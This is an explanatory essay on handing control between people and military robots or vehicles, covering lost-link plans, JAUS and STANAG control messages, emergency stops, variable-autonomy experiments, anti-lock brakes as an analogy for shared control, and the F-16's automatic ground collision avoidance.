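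Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that the generals would act together. In the shortest such exchange, the sender of the last message gets no reply, so he acts the same way whether or not it arrives. The guarantee must hold even if the enemy captures this messenger, so the recipient must also act the same way without the message. The generals could therefore leave it out and keep the guarantee, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. The argument does not rule out an exchange with no messages, but generals who never communicate cannot agree on an hour.

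Sending several copies of a message makes a failure less likely but does not rule it out. If the radio loses one message in ten at random, it will lose all five copies of a message about once in 100,000 attempts. But losses behind a building or under jamming are not random, so all five copies can be lost together.

A designer can still make the weaker guarantee that a station has control whenever its display shows "Driving", however slow the link is. Suppose each command extends the station's control by a fixed period *T*. A command leaves the station at time *s* and reaches the vehicle at time *r*. The vehicle extends the station's control until *r* + *T* and acknowledges the command. When the acknowledgement arrives, the station extends its "Driving" display only until *s* + *T*. Since *r* cannot be earlier than *s*, the display never shows "Driving" after the station's control has run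 out on the vehicle, provided that both clocks run at the same speed.

This guarantee fails if the vehicle gives control to someone else before the period ends, as it did for a tenth of a second in the table. To prevent this, the vehicle could wait until the roof station released control or its period ended. But that rule would work poorly when a commander needs to take the vehicle away from a driver who is making a mistake.

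### What the robot does when the link is gone

A robot that has lost its communications link cannot receive instructions, so someone has to set its lost-link behaviour beforehand, and the operator has to know what it is. The usual choices are to stop, return or continue.

Stopping suits a slow ground robot, because standing still requires no further decisions. But it is dangerous on a railway crossing, in traffic, or in view of an enemy. A robot that stops behind the building blocking its signal will stay out of contact. Aeroplanes cannot stop, and a small drone with rotors can hover only until its battery runs down.

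Returning often restores contact, since the robot heads back towards places where the link worked. But soldiers following on foot may be in its way, or someone may have blocked the path since it passed. A robot that goes straight back to its operator can also lead an enemy there.

The Predator B at Nogales had a more elaborate plan, which was to fly a loop of set positions and altitudes until contact returned. It could not land by itself, so if contact never returned, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop. The NTSB found that the planners had not adequately considered keeping the loop away from people and property, and recommended that such aircraft be able to fly to a safe zone for a crash landing.

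The investigators also found that pilots did not know the path their aircraft would first take after losing contact. One pilot had entered a lost-link altitude for the take-off area and did not change it when the aircraft entered an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of its reserved airspace, to a height where regaining contact would have been harder. A lost-link plan can become wrong during the mission, so the operator has to update it while the link still works.

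Continuing the task makes sense when the loss of contact is likely to be short. A vehicle that loses its link behind a building may regain it after thirty metres if it drives on, but could wait for hours if it stops. However, nobody can call off the task if circumstances change before contact returns. This risk matters most for weapons, and some armed drones are built to continue their attack after jamming cuts the link.

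The best choice can also differ between tasks on the same machine. The armed vehicle could lock its gun as soon as contact fails but keep driving for up to thirty metres along a route the soldier has already drawn, then stop. This would be more useful than switching straight to Hold, but the soldier would have more to remember about a vehicle she can no longer see.

### Control requests in JAUS and STANAG 4586

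Robots and control stations from different manufacturers need a common set of messages to transfer control. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) is a family of standards from the engineering body SAE International. One of them, the *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, includes a service called Access Control, which manages "preemptable exclusive control for safety critical operations". Control is "exclusive" because only one client (a control station or another piece of software) has it at a time, and "preemptable" because a client with more authority can take it away.

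A client asks for control with a message that contains its authority code. According to OpenJAUS's *Core_v1_1ServiceSet*, a reference for developers, the service always grants control to the client with the highest authority among those requesting it. Other messages confirm, reject or release control, or report who has it. In Active-IST, a software implementation of JAUS, designers can set how often the controlling client must re-acquire control to keep it. This period is much like *T* in the calculation above.

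The rule against two controllers has an exception in JAUS. Once a client has control, the robot ignores commands from all other clients except, according to OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl*, those with higher authority. A commander's station could apparently override the driver without first taking control. This is useful if the driver is about to hit someone. But if the commander sends only one correction, the driver has to work out why the vehicle didn't follow the stick and whether she still has control.

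Judging by their names, none of the service's eleven messages compares the new controller's inputs with the robot's state. A robot could implement Access Control correctly and still repeat the accident at Nogales, unless its designers added a step to match the two.

NATO's STANAG 4586, which covers drones and their control stations, defines five levels of interoperability, which are unrelated to levels of autonomy. At level 1 a station receives sensor data indirectly, and at level 2 it receives the data directly from the drone. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. A station requests a particular level, and a software module specific to that type of drone translates between the standard messages and the aircraft's own.

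The levels allow a partial handover, in which an infantry unit takes over the camera while a distant crew keeps flying the aircraft. They also make the request more precise, because a station that requests level 3 is not requesting control of the engine. At Nogales, the same lever could control either the camera or the engine, depending on which console was being used to fly the aircraft, and a standard message format would not have corrected that.

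### Commands that should not wait

An emergency stop should skip the handshake, because nearly every step takes time. If the vehicle waited for the sender to confirm a stop, it would travel further towards a person in the road, and the confirmation might never arrive. A mistaken stop usually delays a slow ground vehicle by a minute or so, while a missed one may kill somebody. The vehicle should therefore brake on the first valid stop message from any authorised station, even one that is not driving. JAUS provides for this with separate messages to set and clear an emergency, which OpenJAUS lists under a different service from Access Control.

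A safer arrangement than relying on a stop message is to let the vehicle move only while it receives a signal permitting it to, and to make it brake when the signal ends. A lost message then causes an unnecessary stop, whereas losing a stop message could leave the vehicle moving when it needs to stop. In war, however, an enemy can halt the vehicle by jamming the signal.

Some robots need power while they stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a stop that cuts power at once from one that keeps the power on until the machine has stopped moving. A robot arm holding a heavy shell needs the second kind, because it may drop the shell if it loses power.

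Releasing control abruptly is even more dangerous in flight. A drone with rotors falls if its motors stop, and an aeroplane that loses its engine can stay up only as long as it can glide. The stop button for an aircraft should normally make it abandon its task and circle at a safe height. Some test ranges can also end a flight deliberately, but they give this job to a safety officer independent of the crew. Switching control between consoles should disturb the aircraft even less. At Nogales, the safest rule would have been to leave the fuel valve as it was until somebody deliberately moved it.

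Starting a machine should require more checks than stopping it, because people may be standing next to it, believing it is off. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. A Navy spokesperson said that, according to a preliminary investigation, the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced the command, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy did not confirm this.

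In July, during another test off California, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies struck its side, rode over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters revealed the collision in August in a report Dawn carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents arose from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

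If that account is right, a handshake on such a boat involves at least three parties: the operator, the onboard system and the separate software that directs it. All three need the same record of who controls the engine. A boat under tow also needs a mode that blocks every engine command until somebody deliberately unlocks it. The public reports don't say whether these boats had either safeguard. The July collision also shows a weakness of stopping as a fallback, since a stopped boat is safe only if the boats around it avoid it.

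### Letting the robot start the change

So far, a person has asked for each transfer. Manolis Chiou, a roboticist then at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues tested how well people choose when to switch, and later whether a robot can help. The UK Ministry of Defence helped fund the work.

In their first study, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back under three conditions. In one, they steered by hand throughout. In another, they clicked destinations on a map and the robot drove itself there. In the third, they could switch between the two modes at any time by pressing a button.

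The experimenters made driving harder for both the robot and the operator. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which disrupted its autonomous driving. In another, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same object in different positions. Operators had to give the cards priority over driving.

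Operators who could switch between steering by hand and letting the robot drive finished slightly faster than those who only steered by hand, and had about a quarter as many collisions. They also found the job easier, though letting the robot drive throughout was easier still. Switching didn't help them with the cards, which took about 40 seconds per set in all three conditions, compared with 33 seconds when people had no robot to look after.

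The result supports giving operators a switch, but the maze suited switching unusually well. The noise and the cards never came at the same place, so either the operator or the robot was always unimpaired. In combat, the same smoke or explosion might impair both. Operators also switched for reasons other than a failing robot. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017) describes one operator who switched 37 times in one run, taking over briefly wherever he thought the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners.

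Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then let the robot start a switch too. Their software compares the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal driver would reach on the way to the same goal. The difference at each moment is *e*, and the software keeps a running average of it:

*E* (new) = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E* (old).

The first version switched control whenever *E* exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If the operator lets go of the stick and *e* jumps from zero to 0.1, the largest value the system uses, then *E* after *n* updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the twentieth update. The averaging keeps a brief hesitation from triggering a switch, but it also slows the response to real trouble. This version still switched too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced the fixed limit with graded rules.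 One rule prevents a switch while the robot is reversing, because an operator backing out of a corner also makes no progress.

Tests of the new version used the same simulated maze and then a real robot in a university building. The table gives average results from all three experiments. Workload is the score on a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means a harder task.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Time (s) | Collisions | Workload |
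|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, simulator, 23 people | Nobody, steering by hand | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| 2016, simulator, 23 people | Nobody, robot driving | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| 2016, simulator, 23 people | Operator | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |
| 2019, simulator, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 | 0.63 | 43.6 |
| 2019, simulator, 16 people | Robot | 392.3 | 0.81 | 28.9 |
| 2019, simulator, 16 people | Either | 374.2 | 0.38 | 33.2 |
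| 2019, real robot, 12 people | Nobody, steering by hand | 366.3 | 0.25 | 38.9 |
| 2019, real robot, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 | 0.08 | 25.9 |
| 2019, real robot, 12 people | Either | 349.5 | 0.08 | 29.9 |

In the simulator, people were 44 seconds faster when either side could switch, but practice probably explains a good part of the gain. All 16 had taken part in the 2016 experiment, and the researchers reused their old results for the operator-only condition, so everyone had practice in the maze before trying the new system. The software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the people.

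The experiment with the real robot avoided this problem by varying the order of the conditions. Operators searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims, then marked them on a floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and the wireless signal was weak in one office. Operators were significantly faster when only they could switch modes than when they steered by hand. When either the operator or the robot could switch, the average time fell between those two, but neither difference was large enough to be reliable with 12 people.

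The average number of switches rose from 9.1 when only the operator could change modes to 15.1 when the software could too, and the software started 3.4 of those. Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or drove slowly past a box. The software detected a lack of progress towards the goal and switched to self-driving, and the operators, who had not finished, switched back. The software paused for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the conflicts lasted longer. Many operators said they generally trusted the system but found it intrusive at times.

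Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed operators down, or the software may have stepped in more often for operators who were already slow. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the complaints and a flaw in the software both suggest that conflict explains some of the extra time. The software could not detect that the operator's goal had changed from the centre of the room to the sign on the wall.

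Later work has tried to supply this missing information. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework* (2022), Panagopoulos, Chiou and others added estimates of the operator's state and intentions, and reported fewer conflicts and collisions than with the older software, again in a simulator. FleetScape, the 2026 headset display for drone pilots, avoids most of the conflict by letting the pilot decide when to take manual control. Neither its designers nor Grubert and colleagues, in their 2026 position paper, measured how often operators and robots conflicted over control.

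Chiou and colleagues suggest that the operator and the robot could negotiate over control. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over, and the robot could insist if the situation were critical. But negotiating takes time, as does asking for permission, so designers still have to decide beforehand whether the robot's braking or the operator's joystick input takes priority in an emergency.

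## Anti-lock brakes as a model of shared control

The design of anti-lock brakes fixes in advance whether the driver or the computer has priority. When a driver stamps on the brake pedal, she decides that the car should slow down, and a computer then adjusts the brake pressure at each wheel many times a second without needing her approval.

The comparison between anti-lock brakes and military robots does not seem to come from any particular author and is best treated as an illustration. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) lists anti-lock brakes alongside air bags and a system that steers military aircraft away from the ground, but he uses them as examples of automation in vehicles that carry people, not as a model for changing modes.

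### How the brakes work

A braking tyre grips the road best when it turns slightly slower than the car is moving. Engineers measure this difference as slip:

slip = (*v* − *w*) / *v*,

where *v* is the speed of the car and *w* is the speed of the wheel, measured at the tread. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0. A locked wheel, which slides without turning, has a slip of 1, or 100 percent. On a firm, dry road, grip usually peaks at a slip of about 10 to 20 percent, though this depends on the tyre and the surface. Beyond the peak, pressing harder slows the wheel but gives the car less braking, so the wheel can lock within a fraction of a second.

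Few drivers can keep a wheel near the peak in an emergency. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, an evaluation for the US road safety agency, Kahane and Dang (2009) explain that the average driver brakes either too timidly or so hard that the wheels lock. Locked front wheels make the car go straight on wherever the driver steers, and locked rear wheels can make it spin.

An anti-lock system has sensors that measure the speed of the wheels. It usually has no separate measurement of the car's speed, so the controller estimates this from the wheels too. If one wheel slows much faster than a car could, the controller releases the brake on that wheel, lets it speed up, and then reapplies the pressure. This invented example follows one wheel through a cycle while the driver keeps her foot hard on the pedal and the car loses 8 m/s of speed every second:

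| Time | Car | Wheel | Slip | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 20.0 m/s | 17.0 m/s | 15% | Passes on the driver's pressure |
| 0.05 s | 19.6 m/s | 13.7 m/s | 30% | Releases the brake |
| 0.10 s | 19.2 m/s | 16.3 m/s | 15% | Holds the pressure steady |
| 0.15 s | 18.8 m/s | 16.9 m/s | 10% | Reapplies the pressure |

The cycle is over before the driver could have reacted to the rise in slip.

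The agency tested the brakes on a track between 1988 and 1991. In 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel anti-lock brakes switched on, no vehicle turned sideways. With the system off, vehicles turned in 72 of 88 stops on a wet, slippery road sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. The effect on stopping distance depended on the surface. The system typically shortened stops by 5 percent on dry concrete, 14 percent on wet asphalt or concrete and 43 percent on the wet sealant, but lengthened them by 28 percent on gravel, where locked wheels push up a heap of stones that helps stop the car. The main benefit is therefore that the driver can still steer, although many drivers believed it was a shorter stop.

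### Who controls what during a stop

The driver starts braking by pressing the pedal hard. The controller then takes over one subtask, setting the brake pressure, because no person could do it fast enough. The driver's goal throughout is to slow down and go where she is steering. She ends the braking by lifting her foot.

This is an upward transition in the control of brake pressure, and the driver starts it by intervening directly. She gives the machine more to do but keeps the decision to brake, whereas an operator who intervenes usually takes work away from the machine, as the soldier did when she grabbed the robot's control sticks. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the decision to brake stays at level 1, while the control of pressure rises to roughly level 7, since the controller acts and the driver learns from the pulsing pedal that it has done so.

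In a car with cruise control, one press of the brake pedal can transfer control in both directions between the driver and the car. It ends automatic speed control and, if hard enough, starts automatic control of brake pressure. Drivers rarely seem to find this confusing, probably because both changes help slow the car. A robot's designer could likewise let one action change several modes, provided that all the changes serve the operator's purpose.

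The controller also has narrow authority. It can reduce the pressure the driver applies and then restore it, but a basic anti-lock system cannot brake harder than the driver does. Related systems can do more. Brake assist amplifies the driver's input, and electronic stability control can brake individual wheels when a car starts to skid, even if the driver is not braking.

A driver who lifts her foot only partly takes over from anti-lock brakes, because she regains control of the pressure only by braking more gently. She cannot choose to lock the wheels, even on gravel, where that would stop the car sooner. In *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a report for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) propose that a system that can take control from its operator should inform her when it does so and allow her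 to regain control. Anti-lock brakes meet the first requirement if the driver understands the pulsing pedal, but meet the second only partly, though this matters little on most roads.

Christen and colleagues contrast this test with the crash of a US B-2 bomber on take-off in 2008. The flight computer wrongly registered a nosedive and ordered the nose up by 30 degrees. The pilots did not know about this command and, unlike a driver who can abandon a stop by moving her foot a few centimetres, had no means of taking back control. They also had very little height in which to recover, because the aircraft had just left the runway.

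### What drivers did with the brakes

When anti-lock brakes activate, they can make a noise and shake the pedal. Safety officials and carmakers worried that drivers would mistake this for a fault and lift their foot, or would pump the pedal as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. Either reaction interrupts the braking. Because drivers can end the system's intervention at any time by releasing the pedal, they can also end it by mistake.

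From 1995, the agency, carmakers and insurers taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". By then, crash records that did not match the track tests had given them a more serious reason for concern. For various cars, the agency had compared the last two model years without anti-lock brakes with the first two that had them. It divided the number of fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road by the number of fatal crashes between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes hardly affected. This partly corrected for differences in how many cars were on the road and how much people drove them.

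| Fatal crashes, 1989–93 | Ran off the road | Several vehicles, dry road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without anti-lock brakes | 431 | 1,021 | 0.422 |
| With anti-lock brakes | 463 | 858 | 0.540 |

The second ratio is 28 percent higher than the first. Studies published between 2000 and 2002 found smaller increases that were no longer statistically significant, and many experts concluded that the problem had been temporary. But those studies used only two or three years of data. Kahane and Dang used crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that the increase had shrunk without disappearing. These are their results for passenger cars:

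| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | 90% confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Fatal, ran off the road | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Fatal, ran off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +20% to +50% |
| Fatal, hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Fatal, at fault in a collision with another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −20% to −3% |
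| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% | −8% to −4% |
| All severities, at fault in a collision with another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −37% | −45% to −29% |

The brakes prevented many crashes, but their effects on different kinds of fatal crash cancelled out. Kahane and Dang could not explain convincingly why more cars ran off the road.

Part of the increase probably occurred because drivers did not know how to use the brakes. The increase fell from 28 to 9 percent after the publicity campaign, although the two analyses used different methods, and only the later one adjusted for air bags. Newer cars showed about the same increase as older ones, which is evidence against faults in early systems as the cause. Kahane and Dang suggest that some drivers still do not know what to do, or have had little practice because the brakes activate so rarely. Soldiers could have the same difficulty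 with a robot's emergency mode unless they trigger it regularly in training.

Alcohol may have made the early problem worse. Kahane and Dang cite a 2002 study by Harless and Hoffer, which found that between 1993 and 1995 drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes were in 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11 percent fewer. By 1996–98 the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought these drivers had taken longer to learn to use the brakes. This does not explain the increase Kahane and Dang found over the longer period.

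Another possibility is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. The best-known evidence comes from Munich, where the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a taxi fleet in the 1980s. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as similar taxis without them, and observers who rode as passengers judged that drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks. In the United States, however, NHTSA, the road safety agency, measured speeds at the roadside and found that cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but not by a statistically significant amount. Drivers can take risks without speeding, for instance by following too closely or cornering sharply, so the speed measurements don't refute the Munich result. But the agency's simulator and road studies found little sign of more aggressive driving either, which makes risk compensation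 a weak explanation for the American crashes.

Steering seems a more promising explanation. When a panicked driver brakes and swerves, a car with locked wheels goes straight on, but a car with anti-lock brakes follows her steering and may leave the road. The agency's research found little evidence of wild swerves, but Kahane and Dang point out that even moderate steering can start a skid on a wet road, where braking has already used up much of the tyres' grip. Such skids would fit the crash data. Fatal crashes in which the side of a car struck a fixed object rose by 30 percent overall and by 85 percent on wet, snowy or icy roads, and a car that hits something side-on has usually been skidding. This evidence is indirect because crash records seldom show how the driver steered.

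Stability control corrects this kind of skid. An earlier analysis for the agency estimated that adding it to cars with anti-lock brakes cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent. Together, the two systems would reduce these crashes by about 30 percent compared with a car that has neither (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70). The estimate for stability control came from early data, but the difference is large. A mode that starts only when a person acts, as anti-lock braking does, cannot help someone who has not noticed the danger.

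### Which robot tasks meet the same conditions

Anti-lock brakes work well as shared control because braking meets five conditions. The table compares braking with three tasks for the hypothetical armed vehicle: following a route, swerving around a person, and firing at a target.

| Condition | Anti-lock brakes | Following a route | Swerving | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurable variable | Slip | No: position, obstacles and ground all matter | No: clearance, grip and the risk of rolling over all matter | For aiming, but not for identifying the target |
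| Undisputed goal | Slow down and keep steering | Until the soldier changes her mind | To miss the person, but perhaps not on which side | No: people may disagree about whether to fire |
| Short episode | Usually seconds | No: minutes or hours | Yes | For one shot, but not for a search |
| Immediate release | Lift the foot | If the radio link works | Not always safe halfway through | Only before the shot |
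| Safe fallback | Ordinary brakes | Usually stopping | Braking in a straight line, if there is room | Holding fire, unless soldiers need the gun's protection |

Following a route fails mainly because it lasts long enough for the soldier's goal to change. The software that Chiou and colleagues tested could not detect such a change when operators slowed down to read a sign. A hard press on a brake pedal is a much clearer signal than a joystick that has stopped moving. If a human action triggers a robot's change of mode, it should therefore be one that people rarely make for any other reason.

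Some parts of driving meet the conditions. The vehicle could have its own anti-lock brakes, which the soldier could trigger by radio. But the brake controller would have to be on board, because a radio delay of even a fifth of a second would be longer than the whole cycle in the example.

Radio control also makes it harder to tell when the operator wants to stop braking. When the pressure on a car's brake pedal disappears, the driver has almost certainly decided to stop braking. If a remote vehicle stops receiving a brake command, the soldier may have released the control or the radio may have lost the signal. The vehicle should therefore keep braking until it receives a separate command to release the brakes.

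A swerve allows as little time as an emergency stop, so the case for automating it is equally strong. However, swerving can require a choice between hazards, which anti-lock braking does not. Suppose the soldier pushes the stick left to avoid a man in the road, and the vehicle detects a wall on the left. The vehicle could steer right, but an undetected second person may be standing there. Letting go of the stick mid-swerve does not solve the problem either, because the vehicle may already be heading for the wall.

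A more modest design would let the soldier choose the direction while the vehicle limited how sharply it turned, to prevent a rollover. This would be closer to anti-lock braking, because the machine would only reduce what the soldier had commanded. But the American crash figures suggest a risk here too, because drivers who can still steer in an emergency can also steer into something else. Aircraft that recover from a dive automatically need a different arrangement, because an unconscious pilot cannot start the manoeuvre.

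One part of firing closely resembles anti-lock braking. Suppose the soldier has approved a target and pulls the trigger while the vehicle is moving over rough ground. The vehicle could delay the shot for a fraction of a second until the barrel lines up with the target, and cancel it if she lets go. The aiming error is a single measurable quantity, the delay is very short, and the vehicle can only delay or withhold a shot that she has ordered.

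The comparison fails for the decision to shoot, because no sensor measures whether a person is a lawful target the way a wheel sensor measures speed. Lin and colleagues imagine a girl who runs towards an armed robot while chasing a ball. Sensors could easily measure her speed and distance, but an attacker's might be the same. Lin and colleagues argue that a robot might still be less likely than a frightened soldier to shoot her, because it does not panic. That argument supports comparing the error rates of robots and soldiers, but even if it is right, choosing a target is not a technical subtask like controlling brake pressure.

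This division of work is difficult when weapons must act quickly. Militaries use some defensive weapons because people respond too slowly, but Lin and colleagues note that the laws of war and rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target". They suggest the case for relaxing this requirement is stronger with Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, because it is a last line of defence against an imminent threat.

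Phalanx meets some of the conditions well, since it can measure a missile's flight and each engagement is short. But the crew may have switched on its automatic mode long before the missile appeared. A driver brakes in response to something she can see at that moment, so switching on a weapon in advance is more like starting the car. For a weapon to share control the way anti-lock brakes do, a person would have to act in response to the particular threat, and that action would have to authorise only that engagement.

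Release is also harder to design for a weapon than for brakes. An operator can't recall a bullet, but may be able to divert some missiles and drones during their final approach. Lin and colleagues add that an enemy could exploit a "kill switch" that shuts a robot down. Car designers don't have to consider an opponent who tries to release the brakes.

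## Military systems that do more once a person has triggered them

In a few military systems, much as with anti-lock brakes, a person's action starts a mode in which the machine does more. In others, the person acts long before the machine does, or the machine starts the mode by itself. Useful points of comparison are who or what starts the mode, what the machine then decides, how a person can stop it, and how late they can do so.

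The table gives short answers for six systems. Two pull an F-16 fighter out of a dive, one when the pilot presses a button and the other, Auto GCAS, automatically. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that software has flown in mock dogfights. Phalanx guns defend ships against missiles, and active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against rockets. Some Ukrainian drones finish an attack by themselves once the operator has picked a target.

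| System | Who starts the higher mode | What the machine then decides | How a person can stop it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot-activated recovery | The pilot, with a button | How to bring the aircraft level | Flying by hand again | Throughout |
| Auto GCAS | The computer | When to pull up and when to stop | The pilot's override | Throughout, if the pilot is conscious |
| X-62A | The crew | Every manoeuvre | The safety pilot disengages the software | While there is still room to recover |
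| Phalanx, automatic mode | The crew, by arming it | Which object is a threat and when to fire | An order to hold fire | Before each burst |
| Active protection | The crew, by switching it on | Whether a projectile will hit and when to fire at it | Switching it off | In practice, before the attack |
| Drone with a locked target | The operator, by choosing the target | How to follow the target and reach it | Steering away or aborting | Until the link fails or the drone hits |

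### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground because they lose their sense of which way is up, or pass out when a hard turn drains blood from their brain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The pilot-activated recovery system is for pilots who realise they are disoriented. Rocky Jedick, an Air Force flight surgeon, describes a demonstration in The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015). At about 20,000 feet, the pilot turned the aircraft upside down, put it into a 30-degree dive and pressed the button. The computer rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When the pilot pressed the button with the nose pointing steeply upwards, the computer let the nose drop until the aircraft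 was level.

Of the military systems in the table, this is the closest equivalent to anti-lock braking, because the pilot starts the upward transition, the goal is undisputed and the episode is short. But a driver triggers anti-lock brakes by braking as she would anyway, whereas the pilot has to recognise that his senses are wrong and remember to press a button. He won't press it if he feels he is flying level, and he can't if he is unconscious.

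The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that this kind of incapacitation lasts 12 seconds on average, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second would lose 2,700 metres of altitude in those 27 seconds.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, starts the recovery itself. *Loss-of-Consciousness & Spatial Disorientation Auto-Recovery System* (Howard and Johnston, 1986) describes an early version on an experimental F-16. The pilot had to enter an altitude and arm the system, which could then start the recovery without him.

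A set altitude is a crude trigger because the height that an aircraft needs for a recovery depends on how steeply it is diving. Auto GCAS works with a prediction instead. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation from 2009, sets out the steps:

1. The computer looks up the ground ahead in a stored digital map and keeps the greatest height at each distance, which gives it a simple profile of the terrain.
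2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a 5-g pull and a climb.
3. It allows for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the prediction.
4. When the predicted path touches the profile, it starts the recovery, and it gives control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how much the angle matters. Suppose the aircraft flies at speed *v* and dives at an angle *a* towards flat ground, takes one second to roll upright, and then pulls up along a circle. Of the 5 g, about 1 g only supports the aircraft's weight, so about 4 g bends its path upwards. The height lost in the recovery is then

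*L* = (*v* sin *a* × 1 s) + (*v*² / 4*g*) × (1 − cos *a*),

and from a height *h*, the time left before the recovery has to start is (*h* − *L*) / (*v* sin *a*). At 200 metres per second and a height of 1,000 metres, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 87 m | 17.6 s |
| 30° | 237 m | 7.6 s |
| 45° | 440 m | 4.0 s |
| 60° | 683 m | 1.8 s |

A system that always acted at 1,000 metres would interrupt the pilot nearly 18 seconds early in the shallowest dive but have less than two seconds to spare in the steepest. Skoog therefore calls time a better measure than distance.

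Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors, which made it easier to add to existing aircraft, but this means it can avoid only ground that is in its map. It also can't move the F-16's throttle. Jedick warns that if the engine is at idle when the recovery begins, the aircraft quickly loses the speed it needs to manoeuvre, and the system can only notify the pilot.

### Interventions that pilots will accept

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing a collision third among their aims. The system must first do no harm, which means that it manoeuvres only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. It must then stay out of the pilot's way. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they would probably do so much of the time if it kept interrupting low-level attacks.

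To find out how early an automatic recovery could start without annoying pilots, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify pull-ups they had started sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these flights defined a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the computer has to act. It begins when pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery annoying and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

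To test the automatic recovery, pilots flew at a mountain and waited for the system to act. Skoog's plan began with runs that left the crew at least four seconds to react if the system failed, then shortened this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The last figure was a safety limit for the crew, not the setting at which Auto GCAS acts. The pilot-activated recovery was the backup for the automatic one. If the control room called an abort, the pilot engaged this backup with the gun trigger and then recovered by hand.

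Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms did most to win their trust. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned to fly themselves. They liked the two arrows on the head-up display that move together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. The arrows partly solve the problem of uncommanded mode changes, since an alert pilot can see the change coming. However, Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can safely fly. The study can't show whether pilots do this, because it recorded test pilots' opinions rather than how squadron pilots fly.

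A system can prevent most collisions and still raise many false alarms. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study of software that NASA developed, simulated more than 60,000 situations and found that the system prevented 98.5 percent of collisions. On recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, however, it would have intervened needlessly in over 30 percent of them, especially near airports. The software evidently could not distinguish well enough between an aircraft about to land and one about to crash.

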